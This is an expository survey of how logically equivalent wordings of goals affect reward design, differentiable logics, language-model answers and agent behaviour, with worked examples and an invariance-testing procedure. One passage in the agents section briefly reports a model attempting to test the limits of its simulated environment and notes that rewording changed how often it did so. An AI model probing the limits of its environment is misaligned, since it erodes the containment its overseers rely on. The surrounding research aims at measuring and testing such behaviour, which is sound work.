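One measure of robustness doesn't depend on how a formula is written. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) defines the robustness degree as how far one can disturb a signal before the formula changes truth value. Equivalent formulas change truth value at the same points, so they have the same degree. For both parcel goals it is 5, since nothing that happens to the lift can make either goal false. But Fainekos and Pappas note that the degree is hard to compute, so they use rules that work through a formula part by part. The resulting score is never further from zero than the degree, but it can be much closer, as 0.1 is here.

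### An early comparison with hand-made rewards

Li and colleagues compared their robustness reward with hand-made rewards on a simulated arm with three joints. When the arm only had to reach a goal and avoid two obstacles, a well-tuned reward based on distances did about as well. When it had to visit three goals in order, the robustness reward did considerably better. The researchers scored every agent by robustness, which favours the agents trained on it.

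Their test on a physical robot doesn't have this problem. The robot put a slice of bread into a toaster in all ten trials after training on the robustness reward, but never learned when to open its gripper with the hand-made one. These experiments, from 2016, used a simple learning algorithm and didn't compare different wordings of a formula.

A robustness score covers a whole attempt, so the agent receives it only at the end. *Distributed Control using Reinforcement Learning with Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Liu and Belta, 2022) therefore combines the score with an automaton that provides additional rewards after each step.

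### Why other scoring rules have the same problem

Taking the minimum has a drawback for training, because improving any part of a conjunction except the worst one doesn't raise the score. Researchers have therefore tried other rules, especially for training neural networks to respect logical constraints. Many of these rules give each statement a truth value from 0 to 1, and some score "and" by multiplying the values. Under those rules, if p has the value 0.8, "p and p" has the value 0.64.

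*Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (2024) compares six rules. Four of them show the trade-off:

| Rule for "and" | "p and p" scores the same as p | Grouping makes no difference | Improving any part helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Yes | Yes | No |
| Product | No | Yes | Yes |
| DL2, which adds up penalties | No | Yes | Yes |
| STL, a kind of weighted average | Yes | No | Yes |

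According to *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026), the STL rule was designed mainly to have the property in the last column, which researchers call shadow-lifting.

No rule in the table has all three properties. To see why, suppose that a rule ignores order, grouping and repetition, and that improving either part of a conjunction always raises its score.

1. "p and (p and q)" scores the same as "(p and p) and q", because grouping makes no difference.
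2. That scores the same as "p and q", because repetition makes no difference.
3. So replacing q with "p and q" in the second part of "p and q" leaves the score unchanged. Since any improvement there would raise it, "p and q" must score the same as q.
4. The same argument with p and q exchanged shows that "p and q" scores the same as p.
5. So p and q always have the same score, which is absurd.

A designer who wants the agent to gain from every improvement must therefore accept that some trivial rewrites will change the reward.

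### Losses that ignore the wording

Another option is to score the set of situations that satisfy a formula, instead of scoring its parts. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, do this for neural networks whose outputs are probabilities. They imagine drawing "true" or "false" for each output independently, with the probabilities the network gives. The semantic loss is

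−log(the probability that the draw satisfies the formula).

Suppose a network gives "the parcel is on the shelf" a probability of 0.8 and "the lift is working" 0.6. The shorter goal has a probability of 0.8. Two situations satisfy the longer goal, one with the lift working (0.48) and one without (0.32). Their probabilities also add up to 0.8. Xu and colleagues prove that equivalent formulas always have the same loss.

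Wording has much more effect in Łukasiewicz logic, a fuzzy logic where "or" adds truth values up to a limit of 1, and "and" adds them and subtracts 1, down to a limit of 0. Take the constraint that exactly one of three outputs is true, and suppose each output has the value 1/3. We can write the constraint in two equivalent ways:

- As a list of cases: only the first is true, or only the second, or only the third. Each case has the value 0, so the formula has the value 0, or completely false.
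- As a list of rules: at least one is true, and no two are true together. Each rule has the value 1, so the formula has the value 1, or completely true.

The semantic loss uses the probability 4/9 for both.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains the same agent on two equivalent formulas and compares its behaviour. The closest is a test by Xu and colleagues, who trained a network to recognise handwritten digits using two fuzzy versions of the "exactly one" constraint. Neither gave a useful training signal, so they reported no accuracies for them. The printed formula for one version requires exactly two of three outputs to be true, probably because of a misprint, so the two versions may not have been equivalent. Adding the semantic loss raised the network's accuracy from 78% to 98% with only 100 labelled digits.

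The disadvantage of the semantic loss is that it can require a lot of computation. Xu and colleagues first convert the formula into a circuit, then calculate the loss in time proportional to the circuit's size. The conversion is very hard for some formulas, as with the canonical forms described earlier.

### Rewards for satisfying the formula or not

The simplest reward is 1 if the formula turns out to be true and 0 otherwise. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) defines temporal-logic objectives this way. Under this reward, equivalent formulas rank all policies in the same order, as they do for the ideal maximiser described earlier.

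Learning algorithms usually work with discounted rewards, which can change the objective again. Suppose the goal is "eventually reach A", reaching A earns 1 point, and the discount factor is 0.9. One route reaches A immediately half the time and otherwise never does. Another has a 1% chance of reaching A at each step, so it is certain to get there eventually. The first route is worth 0.5 and the second only about 0.09, so the agent takes the route that fails half the time. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward avoids this problem for all transition probabilities, even if the reward depends on the agent's whole history.

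Many automaton methods have a similar gap. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) notes that their rewards match the formula only as their settings approach a limit they can never reach. It adds that an early translation from 2014 turned out to be partly wrong. We can infer that equivalent formulas may get different rewards at any fixed discount factor, because their automata may pass through the rewarded states at different rates.

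Littman and colleagues instead change the logic so that operators can expire. While the agent waits for "eventually p" to come true, the formula has a small fixed chance of failing at each step. Each operator in a conjunction has an independent timer. This implies that "eventually p, and eventually p" is a different objective from "eventually p".

Suppose the chance of expiring is 10% per step. A slow route always reaches p after five steps, and a fast route reaches p immediately half the time and otherwise never.

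| Goal | Slow route | Fast route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventually p | 59% | 50% | Slow |
| Eventually p, and eventually p | 35% | 50% | Fast |

Writing the goal twice therefore makes an ideal agent take more risks.

Even if the reward matches the formula exactly, the formula's wording can affect how long the agent takes to learn. The agent has to learn what to do for each combination of its own state and the automaton's state. In one of Littman and colleagues' examples, this turns a grid with 25 states into a problem with 98. If a designer adds "the lift breaks down at some point, or it never does" to the parcel goal, software that doesn't simplify the formula may build an automaton that also records whether the lift has broken down yet. The best way to deliver the parcel stays the same, but the agent may have to learn it twice, once for when the lift has broken down and once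 for when it hasn't.

For tasks that end, we can avoid this by reducing each automaton to the smallest deterministic one that accepts the same sequences. Equivalent formulas all reduce to the same automaton, which makes it a canonical form.

### Objectives that no wording makes learnable

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) ask when an agent can be confident that it has learned a nearly optimal policy after a limited number of interactions. They require the same number to be enough in every environment with a given number of states and actions.

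Two environments illustrate the difficulty. In one, the first action reaches the goal with a small probability p, and the second falls into a trap with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. The other environment swaps the two actions. Until the agent sees one of the rare events, it can only guess which action is right. If p is one in a million, 10,000 interactions have about a 1% chance of producing such an event. For any fixed number of interactions, a small enough p makes the agent's experience almost useless.

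Yang and colleagues prove that this kind of guarantee is possible only for formulas whose truth is settled within a fixed number of steps, such as "the door is shut now and at the next step", and so not for "eventually reach A" or "always avoid B". Whether a formula is settled within a fixed number of steps depends only on which sequences satisfy it, so equivalent formulas are either all learnable in this sense or all unlearnable. A designer can add a deadline, but that changes the objective. The theorem covers the worst case, and agents often learn tasks without this guarantee in practice. A guarantee may also be possible if the agent knows something about the environment, such as how small p could be.

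### Learning through a differentiable simulator

Even when an agent can learn a task, an automaton may give it very few rewards. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation*, give the example of a cart that must move the tip of its pole to two heights in turn while staying under a speed limit and repeatedly returning to a set stretch of track. The automaton has three states with 64 transitions each, and only one transition earns a reward.

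Their solution is to replace yes-or-no conditions with probabilities. If a condition requires a quantity g to be above zero, they treat it as true with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)). The automaton is then partly in several states at once, and its reward changes smoothly with the agent's actions. With a simulator that can calculate derivatives, the agent can then find which small changes to its actions would increase the reward.

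With these smooth rewards, two algorithms that use the derivatives learned nearly optimal policies for the cart within 20 million steps. Of two standard algorithms that don't use the derivatives, one earned no meaningful reward in any run after 100 million steps, and the other failed in one of five runs. Across the tasks, the new method earned up to twice as much reward as the standard algorithms. When Bozkurt and colleagues gave the derivative-based algorithms the original yes-or-no rewards, those algorithms mostly did worse than the standard ones, so the improvement came largely from the smooth rewards.

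We can infer from the construction that the idle clause doesn't affect these rewards, because the probabilities of "the lift is working" and "the lift is not working" add up to 1. But rewriting a numerical condition does change them. If x is 11, "x is above 10" has a probability of 73%, while "2x is above 20" has a probability of 88%.

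## How language models respond to logically equivalent wording

Language models receive goals as text, so rewording a goal changes the input even when the goal stays the same. Several tests from 2026 reword a question or task without changing its logic and check whether the model's response changes. Most measure answers to questions, and fewer measure decisions or actions.

### Yes-or-no questions

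For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 families of questions. Each family has an original question and four rewritten versions, and the model must answer "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined". In one family, the original question is whether the ground is wet, given that it is raining and that "if it is raining, then the ground is wet". The contrapositive version changes the rule to "if the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". The other versions add a double negation, reverse the question so that the right answer becomes "no", or use the passive voice. The passive versions are a control because they change the wording but not the logical structure.

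These are some of the results, in percent. The last three columns give the share of families where the model got both the original and that column's version right. "High" means the researchers set the model's reasoning effort to high instead of none.

| Model | Original right | All five right | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 98.7 |
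| GPT-5.4-mini, high | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.7 |

Getting all five versions in a family right is harder than getting one right, even for a model unaffected by wording. If GPT-5.4-mini had an independent 98.9% chance of getting each version right, it would get all five right in 94.6% of families. It did so in 60.3%, so most of the shortfall comes from the rewriting.

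GPT-5.4-mini did worst on contrapositives, and so did Claude Sonnet 4, by a small margin. The other models did worst on questions that reword "all" and "some". The contrapositive category includes awkward negative questions that aren't contrapositives, such as one that rewords the question of whether cats are mammals by asking whether someone who claimed the opposite would be incorrect.

These failures are the closest match to the robot example, because the robot's two door rules are also contrapositives. Both versions of the rain question mention only rain and wet ground, so neither a missing concept nor Berto and Özgün's topics can explain the failures. The reasoning is also far too short to exhaust a budget, unlike the factoring at the keypad. The failures look more like those of a robot that could compare its rules in one step but doesn't.

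If that is right, more time to reason should help, and it did help GPT-5.4-mini. Setting its reasoning effort to high raised its score on contrapositives from 72.4% to 94.5%. But telling the model to think step by step, without changing that setting, raised the share of families it got entirely right only from 60.3% to 61.7%.

High effort made no overall difference to GPT-5.4, because a gain and a loss cancelled out. The share of families it got entirely right rose from 50% to 94% for nested negations, but fell from 92% to 20% for questions about "all" and "some". In the "all" and "some" families, the model wrongly answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions. It also did this on 24 of the 50 original questions, so the fault is mostly excessive caution. Gu and Chen call such a family inconsistent, but a model that gave the same wrong answer to every equivalent version would also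 fail their test. Without the "all" and "some" families, high effort raised the share GPT-5.4 got entirely right from 85.7% to 97.7%.

Gu and Chen ran these tests in April 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current models fail.

### Separating rewording from noise

A model can answer the same question differently on two runs, so a test of how rewording affects answers also needs to measure that variation. In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) built reasoning problems from facts and "if … then" rules. They then rewrote the rules by turning "if p then q" into "not p, or q", by adding double negations, or by applying De Morgan's laws. In a mixed set, they picked one of these three methods at random for each reasoning step.

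When the mixed set replaced the original problems, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B changed their answers to between 21.1% and 37.5% of problems. That is about 20 percentage points more than when they were given the original problems twice.

The models' accuracy also fell on the mixed set, by up to 20 points, so the rewritten problems may be harder. To test this, Liu and colleagues compared rewritten sets with each other. o3 went from right to wrong on 12.5% of problems between the mixed set and the "not p, or q" set, and from wrong to right on 10.8%. Qwen3-Next-80B changed 19.2% of its answers between the same two sets, compared with 2.6% from noise alone.

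Answers flip both from right to wrong and from wrong to right, so the changes don't depend on one set of problems being harder overall. But each wording could still make different problems harder. The amount of work each wording takes would then cause flips, as would any failure to recognise that the two wordings are equivalent. Accuracy was lower on the mixed set than on the original problems, so more answers must have flipped from right to wrong than from wrong to right between those two sets.

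Explaining the rewriting rules in the prompt had little effect on the models' accuracy. On the mixed set, Gemini's accuracy rose from 67.7% to 70.4%, and Qwen's fell from 66.9% to 66.1%. This fits the earlier point about impossible worlds, that information about an equivalence helps only an agent that can apply it.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, tested a wider range of changes. They used metamorphic testing, a software engineering method that compares a program's outputs on related inputs, so testers don't need to know the right answers. Their software starts from a problem in first-order logic, changes the formula in one of 20 ways, and has a language model translate the result into English. It produced 76,298 pairs of problems, and the researchers tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 3,091 of them.

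One of the 20 changes adds an idle clause, as in the parcel example. It adds "or five times five equals one" to the conclusion "TikTok has chat features or video features". Another change adds a clause that is always true, and a third adds a double negation. All three alter the conclusion, and Zhou and colleagues found that models were particularly sensitive to changes there. A model that can answer the original question can surely compute five times five, so a missing concept is again an unlikely cause. The clause may distract the model, or sentences like this may have been rare in its training data.

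The models were also particularly sensitive to renaming, which replaces "TikTok" with "a" and its properties with letters such as "P". Renaming keeps the form of an argument but changes its meaning, so a model that draws on what it knows about TikTok can respond differently without missing any equivalence. Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning only partly reduced the inconsistencies. Some of the remaining inconsistencies could be translation errors, although the researchers checked a sample of the reported failures and found few that were false.

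### Giving the model a decision diagram

Liu and colleagues also trained models to be more consistent by giving them each problem's binary decision diagram, the canonical form described earlier. The method works like this:

1. Convert the problem into a decision diagram. The order of the questions comes from working backwards from the query to the facts and rules that bear on it.
2. Have a small neural network, the encoder, turn the diagram into a list of numbers. Training gives diagrams with the same structure similar numbers, and diagrams with different structures dissimilar ones.
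3. Translate these numbers into the form that the language model uses internally for text.
4. At certain layers of the language model, let its processing of the text draw on the numbers. The model learns how much weight to give them.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,500 problems that used only "if … then" rules, and tested it on 900 new problems and their rewritten versions. They compared three ways of training: imitating worked solutions, and two reinforcement learning algorithms called PPO and GRPO. These are the results for the mixed set:

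| Training | Answers changed, without diagrams | Answers changed, with diagrams | Accuracy, without diagrams | Accuracy, with diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 19.0% | 15.8% | 63.5% | 65.1% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.9% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| GRPO | 37.1% | 16.6% | 62.7% | 66.8% |

With reinforcement learning, the diagrams cut the share of changed answers by more than half, but accuracy rose by only two to four points, so much of the gain in consistency must come from problems where the model now gives the same wrong answer to both versions. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by human experts, the diagrams raised accuracy under GRPO from 62.1% to 65.0%.

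The diagrams don't guarantee consistency, because the model also reads the original text, and it still changed about one answer in six or seven. Adding a written description of the diagram to the prompt after imitation training raised the share of changed answers from 19.0% to 21.3%. A canonical form evidently helps only if the model has learned to use it.

These results are consistent with a limitation caused by training. The models were trained on one form of rule, and what they learned carried over imperfectly to the others.

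### When restating a task helps

If a model's performance depends on the wording, some rewordings should improve it. *Same Task, Different Statement* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models on 1,064 problems in maths, logic and programming. A language model without access to the answers rewrote each problem in several ways. Some versions spelled out the subgoals, some recast the problem as a different kind of task, such as planning or verification, and some removed surface detail. Every version had to keep the same meaning, constraints and correct answer.

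The models solved between 43.7% and 63.6% of the original problems. When the researchers picked the best version of each problem after seeing the results, the scores rose to between 80.0% and 86.4%, an average gain of 27.6 points. Picking afterwards exaggerates the benefit, because each extra attempt gives a model another chance to be right. But extra attempts at the original wording, or at free paraphrases, raised the scores much less.

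A more realistic test used a fixed rule for choosing when and how to rewrite a problem. The researchers derived the rule from one set of problems and applied it to another, where accuracy rose by 11.0 points on the problems selected for rewriting. When GPT-4o made the choice without the rule, accuracy fell by 5.6 points on a similar share of problems, and random choices changed it by only 0.8 points. The best kind of rewriting depended on the problem. For example, spelling out subgoals helped with searching and classifying, while removing detail helped with questions about causes.

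This pattern is consistent with limits on computation and attention. Like the plain instruction at the keypad, a problem with its premises set out clearly leaves less work to do than the same problem told as a story. But part of the gain may come from the model that rewrote the problems. Although Zhang and colleagues did not let it include intermediate results, it still had to find each problem's structure, which is part of solving it.

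### Decisions about moral dilemmas

Unlike the tests described so far, those in *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) used questions with no agreed answer. Elkins and Chun gave 23 models 14 moral dilemmas, each with four different proposals, and asked whether the models agreed with each proposal. About 30 runs for each combination produced 39,975 usable decisions.

In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just worked at a store that would be easy to rob. The four proposals are that he should rob the store, that he should not rob it, that he should save his daughter even if he must rob it, and that he should not save her if he must rob it. Elkins and Chun count a model as endorsing the robbery if it agrees with the first or third proposal, or disagrees with the second or fourth. Let P(f) be the share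 of runs in which the model endorses the action under proposal f. Then

variation index = the highest P(f) − the lowest P(f).

The index is 0 if the model endorses the action equally often under all four proposals, and 1 if the model always endorses the action under one proposal and never under another. A model that always rejects the robbery and a model that always endorses it both score 0.

A companion paper by Elkins and Chun (2026), *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gives figures for the robbery dilemma. For eight commercial models from US companies taken together, they come to:

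| Proposal | Models agreed | Counted as endorsing robbery |
|---|---|---|
| He should rob the store | 40% | 40% |
| He should not rob the store | 2% | 98% |
| He should save his daughter even if he must rob it | 44% | 44% |
| He should not save her if he must rob it | 100% | 0% |

The index for these pooled figures is 0.98 − 0 = 0.98. For only the first two proposals, it is 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58.

In the 23-model audit, the index averaged 0.52 over all models and dilemmas. It averaged 0.36 for both US commercial models and Chinese ones, and 0.81 for small open-source ones. Removing the randomness from the models' answers did not reduce it. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 scored 0.23 and the non-reasoning version 0.48, but the two versions of Kimi K2 were closer, at 0.32 and 0.39 respectively. Scores for single models are not very stable. For example, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.00 in this audit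 and 0.18 in the companion paper.

### What the variation index really measures

The four proposals aren't equivalent, so the index doesn't measure sensitivity to equivalent wording. As acknowledged in the companion paper, the last two differ from the first two in more than a "not". They bring in the daughter and make the robbery a condition of saving her. Someone's responses to them can therefore differ from their view of the robbery alone without being inconsistent.

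Even the first two proposals aren't the exact negations that the index requires. "He should rob the store" and "he should not rob the store" can't both be true, but they are both false if robbing it is permissible and not required. Someone with that view would disagree with both proposals. The index would count them as endorsing the robbery under the second proposal but not the first, and would give their consistent opinion a score of 1, the worst possible result.

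Elkins and Chun reply that models' responses almost never treat the action as permissible but not required. They had two people read a sample of 198 responses, including the explanations, and code the position each response supported. Only one of the 198 judged the action permissible but not required.

The coders found that 39 of the 102 responses scored as endorsements were not endorsements. In 25 of those 39, the model answered "disagree" to a proposal against the action, then argued against the action in its explanation. The response format put the decision before the explanation, so the model had to choose a label before it had written any reasoning.

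Using the coders' judgements, Elkins and Chun estimate that the models endorsed the action in 34% of cases under "should" and 26% under "should not". The uncorrected figures for the small open-source models were 24% and 77%. The corrected figures are rough because they cover all the models together and come from a small sample, but they suggest that much of the measured instability comes from models mislabelling a fairly stable moral view rather than changing it. Mislabelling would still cause trouble in a system that uses only the label.

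The raw answers of the small open-source models are consistent with this. They agreed with "should" 24% of the time and with "should not" 23% of the time, so they usually disagreed with both. Elkins and Chun think that these models react to words like "rob" and largely ignore the "not". The models would also produce these numbers if they answered "disagree" to anything that mentions a crime. Either behaviour would be a limit from training, since the models surely have the concept of negation and the sentences are short.

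A test with small models also needs a control for ordinary rewording. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied versions of a story that keep the facts but stress different values or time scales. These versions changed 28.6% of decisions on average, but they are not logically equivalent, so that figure doesn't show how models respond to equivalent wording. The relevant result comes from the study's control, in which plain paraphrases changed between 11% and 23% of decisions, on average, in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Gu and Chen's passive-voice questions provide such a control, but the moral audit has none.

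### What a choice of words reveals

Responding differently to equivalent wordings isn't always a mistake. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, argue that a speaker's choice between equivalent wordings can carry information that a rational listener should use. Somebody who calls a cup "3/4-empty" could have called it "1/4-full", and their reason for choosing one over the other may matter to the listener. The argument takes a few steps:

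1. A speaker chooses between two equivalent wordings, A and B.
2. Some fact C matters to the listener's decision, and the speaker is more likely to choose A if C is true than if it is false.
3. By Bayes' theorem, C is then more probable given that the speaker said A than given that the speaker said B.
4. So the listener has a reason to decide differently after hearing A than after hearing B.

We can apply this to the door, with invented numbers. Suppose the robot thinks it is 50% likely that its designer is mainly worried about fire spreading. A designer with that worry would write the shut rule 80% of the time and the silence rule 20% of the time. Any other designer would write the shut rule 30% of the time and the silence rule 70% of the time. If the robot receives the shut rule, the probability that the designer is worried about fire is

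(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 73%.

If it receives the silence rule, the probability is 22%. When the alarm is on and the door is open, the robot then has a reason to shut the door under the first wording and to silence the alarm under the second.

This is consistent with the proof that an ideal maximiser ignores the wording, because the proof assumes that the sentence is the agent's whole goal. An agent whose goal is whatever its designer wants should instead treat the sentence as evidence of that goal, and logically equivalent sentences can provide different evidence.

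Sher and McKenzie argue that a speaker's choice between two logically equivalent statements, A and B, can give the listener information. A and B have the same consequences, but "the speaker said A" is not equivalent to "the speaker said B". Sher and McKenzie conclude that descriptions must lead to the same decision only if they are "information equivalent", meaning that the choice between them reveals nothing relevant. They think there is strong evidence that this choice reveals something when people describe a single proportion, as with beef that is "75% lean" or "25% fat". They are less sure about choices between gambles.

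The argument doesn't justify the failures on logic questions, because whether the ground is wet follows from the stated premises, whatever the questioner's reason for phrasing the rule that way. It doesn't explain the moral audit well either. A proposal that the repairman should not rob the store suggests that the speaker opposes the robbery, which should make a listener less likely to endorse robbing the store. Across all the dilemmas, endorsement did fall among the Chinese models, from 37% to 21% by the uncorrected count, but it rose among the US and open-source models.

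In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) described the same vote to 82 models in two ways, with 20 runs of each. In the first description, anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if fewer than half of all people choose B. In the second, those who choose B die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. The models chose B in 4.3% of runs under the first description and 68.8% under the second.

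Wang and Zhang treat the two descriptions as logically equivalent, but the first omits what happens to people who choose B if at least half do. The second omits whether people who choose A survive when A wins, and what happens in a tie. A reader can fill these gaps sensibly, but whether the descriptions are equivalent depends on how they do so.

The descriptions also give different cues about the other voters. The first presents A as the safe choice, and the second mentions a result in which everyone lives. If all voters read the same text, each can expect the others to respond to these cues. Someone who wants everybody to survive should choose B only if enough others will, so that person could reasonably choose A after the first description and B after the second. The experiment can't distinguish this reasoning from a direct reaction to the wording. The effect varied widely between model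 families. The share choosing B rose from 25% to 35% for DeepSeek's models and from 0% to 100% for Mistral's.

### Agents with reworded instructions

A difference in wording can affect an agent's behaviour at many steps. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, put language models in charge of the files of four simulated public services, such as a hospital planning its staffing, and recorded what the models did over up to 50 turns. The main study varied how much direction the agent received, which changed its objective. A smaller trial changed only the wording and kept the meaning the same. It replaced "Do what you want." with "Do whatever you would like to do." or "It is entirely up to you what you do.", and reworded "You have no assigned task." in two similar ways.

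The trial used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with ten runs for each rewording in each service. Their general behaviour stayed the same, with Llama producing empty or generic files and Qwen mostly reading files without writing any, but how often they took particular actions varied a great deal. The share of runs in which Llama created something or set itself a task ranged from 30% to 100%. In the education service, Qwen stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original wording, in none under one rewording and in all under another.

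In a separate trial with an almost empty set of files, rewording cut one model's attempts to test the limits of its environment from about three turns per run to almost none. A developer who tested only one wording could badly misjudge how often the model behaves this way.

All these differences are hard to interpret because results also changed when the same prompt was run again. When Kozachek and Srivastava repeated one of the original prompts with the same 15 random seeds, the share of runs in which Llama produced something rose from 53% to 100%. Rewording that prompt in the same service had raised it from 53% to between 80% and 100%. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise between identical batches, so something else may have changed, such as the service that hosts the model. Such a change can look like an effect of wording unless researchers alternate the wordings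 between runs.

"Do what you want" is also an unusual instruction because it sets almost no objective. Nearly anything the agent does will satisfy it, so the options are tied, as they were for the robot whose only objective was its safety rule. Even a flawless agent could read the files when given one wording and write a report when given an equivalent one.

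## Writing specifications and rewards for agents that are sensitive to form

A designer can remove an agent's sensitivity to wording, so that the agent behaves the same whichever equivalent form of a goal it receives. Alternatively, the designer can use that sensitivity by picking the form that gets the best behaviour from that particular agent. These strategies conflict, because choosing between equivalent forms has no effect on an agent that treats them all the same.

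### Testing for invariance before release

An invariance test rewrites an input without changing its meaning and checks whether the output stays the same. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which studies whether language models attend first to a living thing or to an object, includes a careful one. A model rewrote each of the study's 285 questions and was told to keep the numbers, the options and their order. Two other models then independently judged whether each rewrite was equivalent, kept the constraints, read naturally and really differed from the original. The researchers dropped any rewrite that either judge faulted, leaving 262. Across four models, they found no reliable shift in how often the models attended first to the living thing.

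That result concerns overall rates, which can stay the same while individual answers flip in both directions. The rewrites were also ordinary paraphrases, and in the tests described earlier some models did much worse on contrapositives than on paraphrases. A test for the robot at the door should therefore include both.

Suppose a developer wants to release the robot with the shut rule. The test could go like this:

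1. Write 400 scenes in which the alarm is on and the door is open. In half of them there is a fire, so the robot should shut the door. In the other half the alarm is faulty and movers are carrying a piano through the doorway, so it should silence the alarm. Standing instructions say that people must hear a real alarm and that the robot must never shut the door on anyone. Without these details the two actions could tie, and switching between them would be harmless.
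2. Tell the robot that a program picked the wording of its rule at random. Otherwise it could reasonably treat the wording as a clue to what the designer cares about.
3. Run every scene once with each wording in the table below, and a second time with the original. Mix up the order of the runs, so that a change in the hosting service can't look like an effect of wording.
4. Record whether the robot shuts the door, silences the alarm, does both or does neither. Count a flip whenever this differs from the first run with the original.

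| Wording | Purpose |
|---|---|
| If the alarm is on, the door is shut | Original; the second run measures noise |
| Whenever the alarm is on, the door is shut | Ordinary paraphrase |
| If the door is open, the alarm is off | Contrapositive |
| The alarm is off or the door is shut | "If" rewritten as "or" |
| The alarm is never on while the door is open | "Not both" |
| If the alarm is on, the door is not not shut | Double negation |

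The noise baseline is the share of scenes that flip between the two runs with the original. Suppose it is 4%, or 16 scenes. If the contrapositive flips 5%, the excess is 1 percentage point, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.9 points. If it flips 9%, the excess is 5 points, give or take 3.4. (Both margins treat the two rates as independent, which slightly overstates the uncertainty.)

A reasonable pass mark requires the excess plus its margin of error to stay below 5 points for every wording. The first result passes and the second fails. With only 100 scenes, the margin would be about 5.4 points, so the robot couldn't pass even with no excess flips. Because a robot that always does nothing is perfectly consistent, the developer should also require the right action in at least 95% of scenes under every wording.

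The robot might also pass by following its standing instructions and ignoring the rule. To check for this, the developer can add 100 scenes in which the alarm is off and the door is shut, and run them with the original rule and with its converse, "if the door is shut, the alarm is on". The two aren't equivalent, and only the converse requires the robot to act in these scenes. The whole test takes 3,000 runs.

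Passing would show that these six wordings of one short rule make little difference in scenes like these. It wouldn't show that the rule is good, or that the robot could handle a rule about hundreds of rooms, which might exceed its computing budget. It would also show little if the developer had trained the robot on the same six wordings. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at Anthropic, where training a model on ethical dilemmas like those in a test reduced its misbehaviour on that test, but not on a separate set of automated audits. A developer should therefore reserve some kinds of rewriting for testing.

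### Translating a goal or stating it several times

Converting every goal into a canonical form would make such a test unnecessary for whatever the agent does after the conversion. But computing that form takes computation, and instructions usually arrive in English, so something has to translate them into formulas first. If a language model does this, it may translate the two door rules differently, which moves the sensitivity from the robot to the translator. This is still an improvement, because a program can check whether two short formulas are equivalent before the robot moves, but can't check the robot's intentions that way.

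Many published principles for AI systems have no agreed translation, and there can be several ways to apply even a fixed text. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways to apply lists of principles for choosing between two answers. A language model either judged with the whole list, or each principle cast a vote and the majority won. The two methods agreed 73% of the time. When different models supplied the votes, they also agreed 73% of the time, compared with 81% for one model with itself. A single model's inconsistency could therefore account for most of the disagreement between models, which is why the door test needs a noise baseline. The paper concludes that developers should evaluate a list of principles together with whatever applies it.

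A designer can also give the agent several wordings and have it compare the actions they lead to. Suppose the robot works out what to do under both door rules, acts if the answers match, and asks a person if they don't. Suppose also that it has two possible actions and picks the wrong one 10% of the time under each wording. If the errors are independent, it asks in 18% of cases, and 1.2% of its unassisted actions are wrong. If half of each wording's errors also occur under the other, it asks in 10% of cases, and 5.6% of its unassisted actions are wrong. If all the errors are shared, the second wording doesn't help. The best extra wordings are therefore those that fail in different situations, and a developer can find them by checking which scenes in the invariance test make the robot's action change with the wording.

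Disagreement can also point to a fault in the rule. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measure a rule's ambiguity by how much reasonable interpreters disagree about whether a response complies with it. They had five language models judge 1,000 real conversations against 56 rules they adapted from Anthropic's earlier constitutions for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of those 20, including one about desiring "solely" humanity's benefit, at least one dissented in over 85%.

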